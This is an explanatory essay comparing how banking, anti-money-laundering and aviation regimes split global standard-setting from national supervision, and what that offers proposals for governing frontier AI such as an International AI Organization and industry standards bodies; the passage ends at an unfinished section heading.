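# Global standards with national supervision: what banking, anti-money-laundering and aviation rules offer AI governance

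## How the three regimes divide the work

Banking, the fight against money laundering, and air safety each have an international body that writes rules and many national authorities that enforce them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes minimum rules for banks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes them for combating money laundering, the practice of passing criminal proceeds through accounts and businesses until they look legitimate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) covers civil aircraft, their crews, airports and air traffic control. All three leave the licensing, inspecting and sanctioning of firms to *national supervisors*, domestic authorities such as the Federal Aviation Administration in American aviation.

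An *international standard* is a minimum rule that states or their regulators have agreed on and expect national authorities to apply. For example, the Basel Committee requires a bank to hold capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. That rule is also *soft law*, meaning that it does not legally bind countries, but a country that ignores it faces pressure from other governments and from markets. All three regimes evaluate *jurisdictions*, which are countries or territories with their own laws and regulators. Hong Kong, for example, has a seat in the FATF separate from China's.

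### The Basel Committee

The Committee was created without a treaty and is housed at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel owned by central banks. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten (large industrial economies) created it at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany had helped to unsettle currency and banking markets. There is little public record of the founding. The BIS's *CB Governors of the Group-of-Ten countries and of Switzerland* (1975), a two-paragraph media release, confirms that the governors had set up a standing committee of experts, chaired by George Blunden of the Bank of England, with members from the countries' banking and supervisory authorities.

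Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. It relies on its members' commitments to put its standards into domestic rules by an agreed date, to undergo reviews of those rules and of their supervision, and to look beyond purely national interests in its decisions. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* adds that the Committee lacks legal personality and that its members' agreements are not formally a source of law. Even so, countries outside the membership widely adopt its standards.

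The Basel Committee's members are 45 central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions. The Committee considers how important a country's banks are to international financial stability when admitting members, so it has never tried to include every country. The BIS provides the secretariat, whose professional staff are mostly on temporary loan from member authorities, and the working groups consist of members' own experts. The people who draft a standard are therefore often colleagues of those who will apply it at home.

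The subject matter is prudential regulation: rules meant to keep a bank able to absorb losses and pay what it owes. The central formula dates from the Committee's 1988 accord:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money, which takes losses first. The weights scale each asset by its riskiness. A bank with $100 billion of loans at full weight needs $8 billion of capital, while the same loans at half weight would need $4 billion. Later accords added requirements, including enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of stress. These are minimums for internationally active banks, and a member may set higher ones. The Committee has also written 29 core principles for supervisors, which cover their powers and how early they should step in.

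### The Financial Action Task Force

The FATF began as a measure against the drug trade. The G7 leaders and the President of the Commission of the European Communities created it in July 1989, alongside steps to cut the supply of and demand for narcotics (FATF, 1990). They invited eight more countries to join for their expertise. The group's first report made 40 Recommendations on national law, the role of the financial system and cooperation between countries. The FATF now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction.

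The FATF's *Mandate* (2019) describes it as an intergovernmental body but is not meant to create any legal rights or obligations. The FATF resembles the Basel Committee in that respect, but it answers to government ministers, whereas the Basel Committee answers to central-bank governors and heads of supervision. The FATF was formally a temporary forum for its first three decades, until the ministers agreed in 2019 to give it an open-ended mandate.

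The FATF lists 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, which has been suspended since 24 February 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council bring the total to 40, the figure given in the Austrian Finance Ministry's *Financial Action Task Force*. Nine regional bodies extend the regime well beyond these members. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the same standards and evaluation system, according to the FATF's *Supporting the Global Network to strengthen the fight against illicit finance* (2025). Roughly four in five of them have no seat of their own in the body that adopts the standards, though the regional bodies take part as associate members. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, provides the secretariat in Paris, and the FATF's members pay for it.

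The Recommendations address governments more than firms. A country should make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and make sure investigators can find out who really owns a company.

### The International Civil Aviation Organization

ICAO is the oldest of the three and the only one based on a treaty. The Second World War left a large network of passenger and freight air routes, but political and technical obstacles hindered their civilian use. The United States invited 55 states to a conference in Chicago in 1944. Of the 54 that came, 52 had signed the *Convention on International Civil Aviation (1944)*, usually called the Chicago Convention, by 7 December, according to ICAO. The delegates had in mind the failure that followed an earlier aviation convention, adopted in Paris in 1919, when it took years of discussion before airlines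 could fly the routes, according to *Back to the Future*, a history from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations.

ICAO is now a United Nations agency based in Montreal, with 193 member countries. Each has one vote in the Assembly, which elects a smaller Council that adopts the standards. Unlike the Basel Committee's seconded officials, ICAO's staff may not seek or receive instructions from any outside authority, and member states promise not to try to influence them.

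ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, ranging from ground markings and pilots' licences to airworthiness and accident investigation. The Convention covers only civil aircraft, except that states must have "due regard" for the safety of navigation when they regulate military, customs and police aircraft.

*Coercive Diplomacy in the Skies (2022)* describes all contracting states as legally obliged to implement ICAO's standards, but the treaty's wording is softer. States undertake to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity". A state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks a different rule necessary, may depart from it but must notify ICAO of the difference. Over the high seas, where no country has its own airspace, the international rules of the air apply directly.

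### Four functions

Each regime has to perform four functions: setting the standard; supervising firms such as banks, airlines and money-transfer companies; evaluating the national supervisors; and penalising countries whose rules or supervision fall short. The national supervisors need evaluating because a good law achieves little if the authority behind it has no inspectors. Fining a bank or suspending a pilot's licence counts here as ordinary supervision.

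| Function | Banking | Money laundering | Air safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Basel Committee. No legal force; members promise to adopt | FATF Plenary, the meeting of all members. No legal obligation; members promise full implementation | ICAO Council. Treaty duty to comply or declare a difference |
| Supervising firms | National bank supervisors. Binding under national law | National supervisors, police and prosecutors. Binding under national law | National aviation authorities. Binding under national law |
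| Evaluating supervisors | Basel Committee, through peer reviews. Members promise to take part; reports are public | FATF and its regional bodies. Members promise to take part; reports are public | ICAO, through audits of states. The audits test oversight duties that states already have |
| Penalising failure | No sanction in the Charter; publicity and peer pressure | FATF lists the country; governments and banks react. No treaty force | ICAO Council reports infractions; formal penalties follow only from disputes between states. Other states can withhold recognition |

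Only the row on supervising firms is the same for all three regimes. In the other rows, a standard's legal form is a poor guide to its strength. ICAO's standards rest on a treaty, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its formal penalties apply only in connection with the procedure for settling disputes between states. Under those penalties, states must close their airspace to an airline, and the Assembly must suspend a state's vote. A bad safety audit triggers neither. The FATF's standards are not binding in international law, yet banks abroad act on its lists.

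Evaluation takes the form of *peer evaluation*, a review of a country's rules or supervision by experts from other countries or from the international body. French and Brazilian officials who assess Canada's banking rules would be doing this. Each regime has its own version:

- The Basel Committee runs the *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme* (RCAP), which checks whether and how members have adopted its standards. For late 2026 the Basel Committee scheduled reports on how Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had adopted its leverage ratio, a capital rule that ignores risk weights.
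- The FATF's *mutual evaluation* covers a country's laws and also how well they work. In June 2026, as FATF (2026) reports, the Plenary adopted evaluations of Canada and Türkiye.
- ICAO audits national aviation authorities under its *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* (USOAP). The subject, as ICAO explains, is the state's capability to oversee safety. An auditor might ask whether the authority has enough qualified inspectors for the airlines it licenses. The *effective implementation score* is the percentage of applicable audit questions that a state answers satisfactorily, so 600 good answers to 800 applicable questions give 75%.

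Four more terms concern penalties. The FATF's *grey list* names jurisdictions under increased monitoring, and its *black list* names high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action. In June 2026 the FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia, while Iran stayed on the black list, according to the US Treasury. A *market-access penalty* is a loss of trade, finance or flights because other countries or firms react to a poor evaluation. For example, a government might refuse landing rights to the airlines of a country that has failed a safety audit. *De-risking* happens when banks cut off clients or whole countries to avoid compliance risk. A London bank is de-risking if it closes the accounts of every importer from a listed country, including honest ones.

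### Why states kept supervision national

Sovereignty is the most obvious reason. The first article of the Chicago Convention recognises every state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace, and the rest of the convention builds on that. ICAO still calls the interpretation and implementation of its standards a "sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities", and refers questions about national rules to the relevant country's authority.

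Supervision stays national partly because of sovereignty and partly because inspectors need legal powers. The authority to enter premises, demand documents, revoke a licence or impose a fine comes from national statutes that national courts interpret. States that joined the Chicago Convention therefore promised to prosecute violators themselves, and the Basel Committee expects each jurisdiction to adopt its standards through its own rule-making process. Anti-money-laundering rules depend most on these national powers, because they work through criminal law, police investigation and the seizure of assets. An international body that supervised directly would need its own police and courts, and no large state has shown much interest in providing them.

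Banking has a further reason to keep supervision national. When a large bank fails, the government that rescues it or compensates its depositors spends its own taxpayers' money. The British government bought most of Royal Bank of Scotland in the crisis of 2008, and it could not have made the Basel Committee pay. A government that may have to pay for a failure will want the final say on how closely the bank is inspected. The argument is much weaker for aviation and hardly applies to money laundering, where bad supervision mostly harms people in other countries.

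A national supervisor also knows the local firms, the language and the usual ways of evading the rules. This knowledge matters because the FATF encourages countries to apply its standards in proportion to their risks, and a cash-based economy with a long land border has different risks from an offshore financial centre. But a supervisor that knows its banks well may also protect them, which is one reason to have outsiders evaluate supervisors.

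### Why they still wanted common rules

Weak supervision in one country can hurt people in another. The BIS's *History* connects the Basel Committee's creation to the 1974 collapses of Herstatt and of Franklin National Bank in the United States, which exposed the lack of efficient supervision of banks' international business. Launderers exploit the same gap. In the Mandate, the FATF's ministers complain of actors who use "lax laws or weak oversight in some countries" to fund weapons programmes. A launderer needs only one lenient jurisdiction with a connection to the world's banks, so strict supervision at home cannot fully protect a country.

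The second worry, above all in banking, was competition between strict and lax countries. Suppose one country requires $8 of capital for every $100 of loans and its neighbour requires $4. Shareholders usually expect a higher return than depositors do, so the first country's banks have higher costs and lose borrowers to the neighbour's. Their government then comes under pressure to relax its rule, even if it believes the rule is right. In the early 1980s the Committee's members saw capital ratios at the main international banks deteriorate just as the Latin American debt crisis was raising the risks. The 1988 accord was meant from the start both to make the system more stable and to remove the "competitive inequality" caused by different national requirements. A common minimum lets a country be careful without putting its own banks at a disadvantage, provided that the other countries actually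 apply it.

Aviation also requires interoperability. A flight may cross several countries in a day, and the crew needs the same signals, codes and procedures in each. Albisinni (2022), an administrative lawyer, argues that such technical subject matter promotes uniformity, at least on a formal level, and that a global regulatory regime meets the need better than a political authority would. He adds that the balance between technical power and political authority remains unclear. This caveat deserves some weight because aviation's twelve thousand technical provisions involve many choices about who pays for what.

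Common rules also allow one country to rely on another's checks. The *home supervisor* is the authority where a firm is based or licensed, and the *host supervisor* is the authority where it also operates. A Canadian bank with a London branch has its home supervisor in Canada and its host supervisor in Britain. *Mutual recognition* means accepting another country's licence or certificate without repeating its checks. The country that registers an aircraft certifies it as airworthy, and under the Chicago Convention other members must accept that certificate as long as the requirements for issuing it meet the international minimum. A Brazilian airliner can therefore land in Lisbon without a new Portuguese inspection of its design.

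These motives create different incentives to comply. A country that neglects aviation standards makes its own aircraft less welcome abroad, so it has some reason to comply even without outside pressure. A country with loose capital rules, or banks that ask depositors few questions, may attract business, at least until a crisis comes or other countries retaliate. The two financial regimes therefore probably need more outside pressure than aviation does. Even with the right incentives, a poor country may fail at aviation oversight simply because it lacks trained inspectors.

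*Frontier AI* raises the same question of who should write the rules and who should enforce them. The term means the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose failures or misuse could threaten public safety, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. American and Chinese companies train most of these models, so a few governments have direct legal power over the developers, while users and potential victims live almost everywhere. *Microsoft's Global Governance (2024)* describes a system that a developer builds in one country and someone in another misuses, causing damage in a third country, or in several at once through a cyberattack. Microsoft sells AI across borders and would benefit from interoperable rules, so its prescriptions call for some caution, but the example is sound. Much like a country under the flight path of a foreign airliner, the third country bears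 a risk that another government supervises. One possible response is *jurisdictional certification*, in which an international body certifies that a country's oversight meets the standard, instead of certifying firms or products. For example, it would examine Japan's AI regulator, and that regulator would supervise the laboratories in Tokyo.

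## Proposals to copy the model for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest plan for certifying countries. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would check national regulators and leave them to supervise AI companies. The design borrows from ICAO, the FATF and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Most of the paper's twelve authors worked at universities and research institutes, and two at Microsoft.

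The plan covers civilian frontier AI and excludes anything a state builds under its own direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. The authors would like arms control for military AI too but expect it to come slowly. They expect the serious risks to appear first in the private sector, where most frontier development takes place.

### From national licences to trade bans

The scheme would work roughly as follows:

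1. Countries with advanced AI industries regulate their own companies, through licences and legal liability for harm, and help other governments to build similar agencies.
2. Governments, companies and civil society agree on minimum standards, and the IAIO turns them into rules that it keeps up to date.
3. The IAIO examines each jurisdiction. To earn a certificate, a country must have adopted the standards in its statutes and must have the capacity to enforce them. The assessment would probably also cover practical results, for which the FATF has a list of 11 outcomes.
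4. Certified countries ban the import or sale of AI products whose supply chains include an uncertified jurisdiction.
5. They may also refuse to export specialised chips, models and other AI goods to uncertified jurisdictions.
6. In the strongest version, a country gets a certificate only if its own law contains these trade bans.

The import ban would cover any product developed with the help of AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. If a Vietnamese engineering firm designed a pump using a model trained in an uncertified country, certified countries would have to turn the pump away, even if Vietnam itself were certified. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a pump which model was used to design it, and the paper concedes that software is harder to control than physical goods.

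Trager and colleagues sketch licences for models, companies and data centres as an example of what a certified country would have to enforce. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than, for example, 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, used to measure computing work). It would have to describe the training procedure, data and hardware to the regulator beforehand, and the developer or an outside party would then evaluate the risks. A company's licence would depend on its security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would have to account for every such chip, turn away unlicensed customers and report those who train frontier models. An unlicensed developer would therefore have trouble finding enough computing power to train a frontier model. Trager and colleagues expect the thresholds to change as algorithms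 improve.

Few countries could staff a regulator of this kind. The IAIO would therefore inspect companies for any government that asked, while the government kept the power to punish them. Even a competent state would gain something from this, because other countries may trust an outside inspection more. Hans Blix, when he ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared its inspections to those of an elevator company, because a sign saying that the building's owner had checked the elevator would reassure nobody.

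Trager and colleagues are less sure about who should run the IAIO. The great powers broadly agree about aviation safety and about keeping nuclear weapons from other states, but their interests in AI diverge, so a UN agency like ICAO might spend its time on their disputes. An independent non-profit organisation or a public-private partnership might avoid this but have less legitimacy. The board could reserve seats for whichever countries have the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues would let a small group of countries start the regime and admit others later.

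### Making enforcement the default

The sixth step is the most original part of the plan. International agreements are often weak because punishing an offender harms the country that does it, while all countries share the benefit. Suppose that Country C loses its certificate, and that each country that bans C's goods gives up $1 billion a year in trade. Every government wants C to be punished but would prefer that others do it, and if they all wait, C loses no trade.

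Under the strong version, a country that keeps buying from C loses its own certificate, and with it free access to the other members' markets. If that access is worth $10 billion a year, banning C's goods is the cheaper choice. A government could no longer spare C by doing nothing; it would have to persuade the other members to change the international rules. Trager and colleagues claim that the condition therefore reverses the usual collective-action problem, because countries have to act together to avoid enforcement rather than to bring it about.

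The claim depends on how many members remain. In the example, a country enforces the ban as long as

cost of the ban < value of access to the markets that still enforce it

and the right-hand side shrinks whenever a member leaves. If one very large economy accounted for $9.5 billion of the $10 billion, its departure would leave $0.5 billion on the right against $1 billion on the left, and the remaining members would have reason to stop enforcing too. Trager and colleagues accept this. They warn that the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade that reduced the agreement to its weaker version or ended it, and they expect the strong version to need more political will at the start.

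The condition also has no effect until the IAIO withdraws a certificate, and governments that feared losing a big trading partner would lobby its board not to. The free-rider problem would then reappear inside the board, where it might be less visible. The evidence for the proposal is also mostly by analogy. The proposal cites parts of maritime regulation, where similar requirements are said to have worked, and a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in which treaties with trade or finance penalties were the most likely to achieve their aims. Neither case involved a product that people can copy over the internet.

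### Why not international inspectors

OpenAI's leaders suggested an IAEA for AI in May 2023, a few months before Trager and colleagues published their plan. Such a body would inspect AI companies itself and refer violations to the UN Security Council. Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators, mainly because they would better protect companies' secrets. To judge whether a frontier model is safe, an inspector may need to see the algorithms, data engineering and training settings that make it powerful. An international inspectorate would employ people from rival countries and be a target for hackers, so these secrets would probably spread. Historians of the IAEA believe that some states used it to acquire nuclear technology in this way. A country with leading AI companies would be reluctant to let such inspectors in.

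They also think the IAEA is too slow to be a good model. The Security Council's handling of violations is highly political, whereas a national regulator can suspend a licence quickly. The IAEA's inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate with the same limits would miss the countries where most of the danger arises.

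National supervision still leaves some risk of leaks, because whoever writes the standards also needs to know what is possible. If a company discovers a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, a threshold based on computing power becomes too lax, but telling the IAIO about the discovery could give it to competitors. The paper suggests copying the IAEA's precautions for secret intelligence, such as briefing only a handful of staff, and acknowledges that states will still hold some things back.

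The argument about secrecy seems right to me as far as it goes, but it has a price.

The proposal leaves the most dangerous companies under the supervision of the governments that gain most from their success. An American or Chinese AI regulator would have stronger reasons than a bank supervisor to protect its companies, since AI matters to military power as well as to the economy. The IAIO would have to detect such favoritism from outside, without seeing the secret information on which the regulator based its decisions.

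### What governments have asked for

Three years later, governments were still at the stage of exploring the idea. On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the leaders of Finland and Norway had initiated. It assigns tasks to three groups:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
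- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

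Compared with the IAIO plan, the call adds an emergency function, which is to summon governments when a technology reaches a certain level. None of the four functions in banking, money laundering or aviation does this. The call contains no penalty, and it does not name an authority to mandate the testing it would make mandatory. It also leaves open whether "verification" means inspecting laboratories, which would lead to an institution roughly like the IAEA, or auditing the governments that supervise them, which would lead to a very different one, roughly like ICAO.

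Twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, counted more than 30 by mid-October. The United States and China, whose governments supervise most frontier developers, were not among the first signatories. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

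A smaller step followed on 9 November, when Finland joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in Paris in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski 2026) argues that Britain should use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to secure global guardrails against loss of control, and that it needs the support of the United States and China to do so.

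*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a November 2025 report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes a more ambitious role for the United Nations, at the centre of a global system. It emphasises representation for countries at different levels of development. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group drawn largely from Chinese companies and institutes, with some members from Europe, Brazil and elsewhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the IAIO plan with Trager and others, but the two documents differ sharply on chip export controls. The IAIO plan offers them as a way to enforce its standards, while the World Internet Conference report describes existing export controls and "technological blockades" as a search for strategic advantage that leaves less room for cooperation. A Chinese government that shared this view would be unlikely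 to welcome a certificate backed by chip controls, though it might object less if the controls applied the same test to every country.

### What the companies have proposed

Most of the schemes that AI executives have proposed are national. The main exception is a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), Altman proposed in the Financial Times a forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. He named aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says the forum would certify both countries and companies, with access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

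This proposal resembles the IAIO in using certificates and market access, but the United States would lead it. The United States has already restricted foreign access to AI models. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, SiliconANGLE reports. Other countries might reasonably worry that a US-led forum would exclude them for reasons unrelated to safety.

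In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes starting with an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

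Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a plan that is less international than the title suggests. Hassabis offers the watchdog as a starting point for shared international standards and hopes that other countries will reach a consensus, but he gives them no seat on it and no procedure for reaching that consensus. The rules could still apply to models from any country. A Chinese or French developer would face an American test for the American market, with no international minimum like aviation's to judge the test against.

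Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wants a national body, but a stronger one. Axios compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration, because the federal agency would have the power to block a model's release from its first day. Fortune (2026) considers Hassabis's version politically astute because the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected a licensing regime and might more easily accept a body that is at arm's length from government and voluntary at first.

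In September 2026, Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation that the three companies were working on a body derived from Hassabis's idea. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that the companies now intend to run the body without government oversight. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing and incident reporting and certify outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and have not set out any enforcement powers.

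OpenAI has said it will advance industry standards "with or without government support" while also seeking mandatory national rules and compatible international ones. In Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company presents laws in California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a US-led global framework. American states would set standards from the bottom up, in the role that national supervisors play in the Basel Committee, but no foreign government is involved yet.

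| Proposal | Reach | Who sets the standard | Who checks companies | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | International | IAIO, with regulators and industry | National regulators, or the IAIO on request | The country loses trade with certified countries |
| Finland–Norway call | International | Governments, perhaps through a new institution | Independent evaluators | None stated |
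| Altman's forum | International, US-led | The forum | The forum certifies companies and countries | Loss of access to models and markets |
| Hassabis's standards body | National | The body, under federal oversight | The body, with federal agencies | Later, exclusion from the US market |
| Amodei's agency | National | Federal agency | Federal agency | Blocked release |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Private | The authority | Auditors that it certifies | Not yet set out |

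Only the IAIO and Altman's forum would clearly evaluate countries. The national and private schemes could improve model testing, but none of them would show a government that it was supervising its companies badly.

Critics also doubt whether the companies should write the rules. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, whereas start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 governments accept the proposal AI executives brought to the summit, provided that governments and civil society help set the standards and that the standards are enforceable.

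### Which parts need to be international

International cooperation is slow and expensive, so a designer needs some way of deciding where it is worth the trouble. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer a test based on four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

- *Cross-border externalities* are harms that one country's AI causes in another, as in Microsoft's example of a cyberattack.
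- *Regulatory arbitrage* occurs when companies move to places with weaker rules. A developer might train its next model abroad to avoid a licensing requirement.
- *Uneven governance capacity* means that some states cannot do the job alone. A small country may have no one who can test a frontier model for biological risks.
- *Interoperability* matters for AI as it does for aviation. A label that marks AI-generated video is of limited use if foreign software cannot read it.

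Dennis and colleagues applied the test to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from internationalising the oversight of computing providers, content provenance (records of where a picture or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk-management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation.

These results support much of the Finland–Norway call, which concentrates on evaluation, common standards and incident reports. They suggest a narrower agenda for the IAIO than that of Trager and colleagues, who thought their regime could deal with harms ranging from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety. A country can do a lot about a biased hiring program by itself, and its citizens may disagree with foreigners about what counts as bias.

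As in aviation and banking, how much outside pressure countries need depends on the reason for adopting a global standard. Countries gain directly from shared expertise and compatible rules, but penalties may be needed to deal with regulatory arbitrage and externalities. Evidence that a standard would greatly benefit the world therefore does not show that every important state will cooperate.

The test also does not determine who should do the work. Even if model evaluation scored highly on all four factors, governments could still choose a single international laboratory, national laboratories with a common method, or an IAIO that certified national regulators.

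### A network in place of a central body

Responding to the Finland–Norway call, Komaitis agrees that testing, standards and incident reporting are essential, but he doubts that a new global institution is the way to achieve them and favours the national laboratories instead. He worries most that governments depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. A new organisation would not solve this if its members still lacked people who could test models themselves.

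He takes his example from the internet, which has no single governing authority. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate network addresses, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names and other identifiers. Security developed in a similar way. In 1988 the Morris worm, an early self-copying program, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was poorly coordinated. A coordination centre followed, but it never became a world authority. Different countries and industries formed their own response teams, which have exchanged information through a common forum, FIRST, since 1990.

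Komaitis would build up the existing AI safety and evaluation institutes and connect them. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a problem with a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. An evaluation in London should be comparable with one in Nairobi, and a vulnerability found in one country should be reported to the rest. This requires common methods, secure channels for sensitive information, controlled access to models, and accreditation to prove that an institute is fit to handle a frontier system.

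The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already written that the search for a single institution faded within a year because the problems, the actors and the geopolitics were too complicated, and that many people now expected overlapping institutions. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at the history of other regimes and found arguments on both sides. They argued that efficiency and political power favour a central body, but that it could turn out slow and brittle.

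Trager and colleagues had anticipated part of Komaitis's argument. They wrote that even if every state set up a regulator, without a central body it would remain unclear whether the rules matched and whether each state was enforcing them. Komaitis's own list of requirements also suggests the need for a central body, since someone has to decide which institutes deserve accreditation. Trager and colleagues describe a comparable arrangement for certifying sustainable timber, in which more than forty organisations inspect forests and companies for the Forest Stewardship Council, but a single body accredits all of them.

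The internet comparison is also weaker where interests conflict. A network operator that reports a vulnerability to FIRST gets useful warnings in return, so it has good reason to take part. A company that holds back a finished model because of a bad test result loses revenue, and its government may fall behind a rival. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was, and he leaves rules and accountability to governments. His network would help governments that want to regulate but lack the expertise, though it would have much less effect on those that have the expertise and prefer to let their companies release their models.

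## Writing the international standard

Even a loose network of national AI institutes would need a way to agree on common test methods. The Basel Committee, the FATF and ICAO have each settled who drafts a rule, who can block it and how outsiders can comment.

### How each body adopts a rule

According to the Basel Committee's *Policy development and implementation review* (2018), any member organisation can join the working groups that draft a standard, and quantitative impact studies help to set the numbers in it. In such a study, banks might calculate how much more capital they would need under a draft rule. The Committee must then publish the draft of any standard for comment, normally for 90 days, or 45 days for a technical amendment.

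The Committee decides by consensus and generally meets three times a year. Members send senior officials, such as the head of banking supervision, with the authority to commit their institutions. For major decisions the Committee also seeks the endorsement of the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision. The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* describes this group as the members' central-bank governors and the heads of supervisory agencies outside the central banks, so the officials who negotiate a standard have to persuade their own superiors.

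Consensus usually means that a proposal passes unless a member objects strongly enough to stop it. Because members cannot be outvoted, one with a serious objection can hold out for changes. The FATF also works by consensus. Under the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), its Plenary adopts the standards and meets at least three times a year, normally in February, June and October. The Plenary can therefore change a Recommendation without waiting for ministers, who meet every two years to set the strategic direction.

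ICAO votes. Article 37 of the Chicago Convention gives it the power to adopt and amend standards, and Article 54 makes this a duty of the Council, which publishes them as annexes to the Convention. An amendment goes through roughly these steps, as Poland's Civil Aviation Authority outlines the early ones:

1. A participant in a meeting of the Council, a committee or an expert panel proposes a change. If the meeting agrees, the proposal usually goes to the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body.
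2. The commission examines the proposal, with the help of working groups if necessary, and carries out a preliminary review.
3. States and international organisations comment on the draft.
4. The commission makes a final review and recommends the amendment to the Council.
5. The Council adopts it by a two-thirds vote, as Article 90 requires, and sends it to every member state.
6. The amendment takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of the member states register their disapproval.

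A state that does not intend to comply must then notify ICAO of the difference under Article 38.

The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 36 seats and can adopt a standard with 24 votes, so no country can block one alone. After adoption, 97 of the 193 member states would have to object to stop it. Silence counts as acceptance, which helps the Council a great deal because many small aviation authorities have no time to study every amendment.

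### A small club or every country

A small club can agree on a standard more easily than a large group of countries can. The Basel Committee's members supervise many of the same international banks and know each other's problems. Consensus among 193 countries would give a veto to many governments that have no large bank to supervise. A club can also start with the countries that are ready, as the G7 did with the FATF.

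The disadvantage of having only some countries write the standard is that those with the weakest rules may well be left out. Universal membership includes them from the start and makes it harder for them to dismiss the rules as foreign. It also suits aviation, which needs the same rules almost everywhere.

ICAO's Assembly, which includes all member states, elects the Council to three-year terms. Article 50 requires the Assembly to give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport, those that contribute most to navigation facilities, and the world's main geographic areas. The largest aviation powers therefore normally get a seat, while a country such as Fiji can vote on who gets the others.

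Only a few countries have leading frontier AI developers, which is an argument for a club. But if the United States and China both joined a body that worked by consensus, either could block any standard. A two-thirds vote would remove this formal veto, but it could not make a government that lost the vote apply the rule to its own companies. ICAO's division of labour may be a more useful model. A council of perhaps 20 states could write the AI standards, with seats for countries that host frontier developers, countries that make the chips, and other regions of the world. A majority of all member states could then reject a standard. This would give countries that only use AI some protection without requiring each of them to approve every technical change.

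### Countries without a seat

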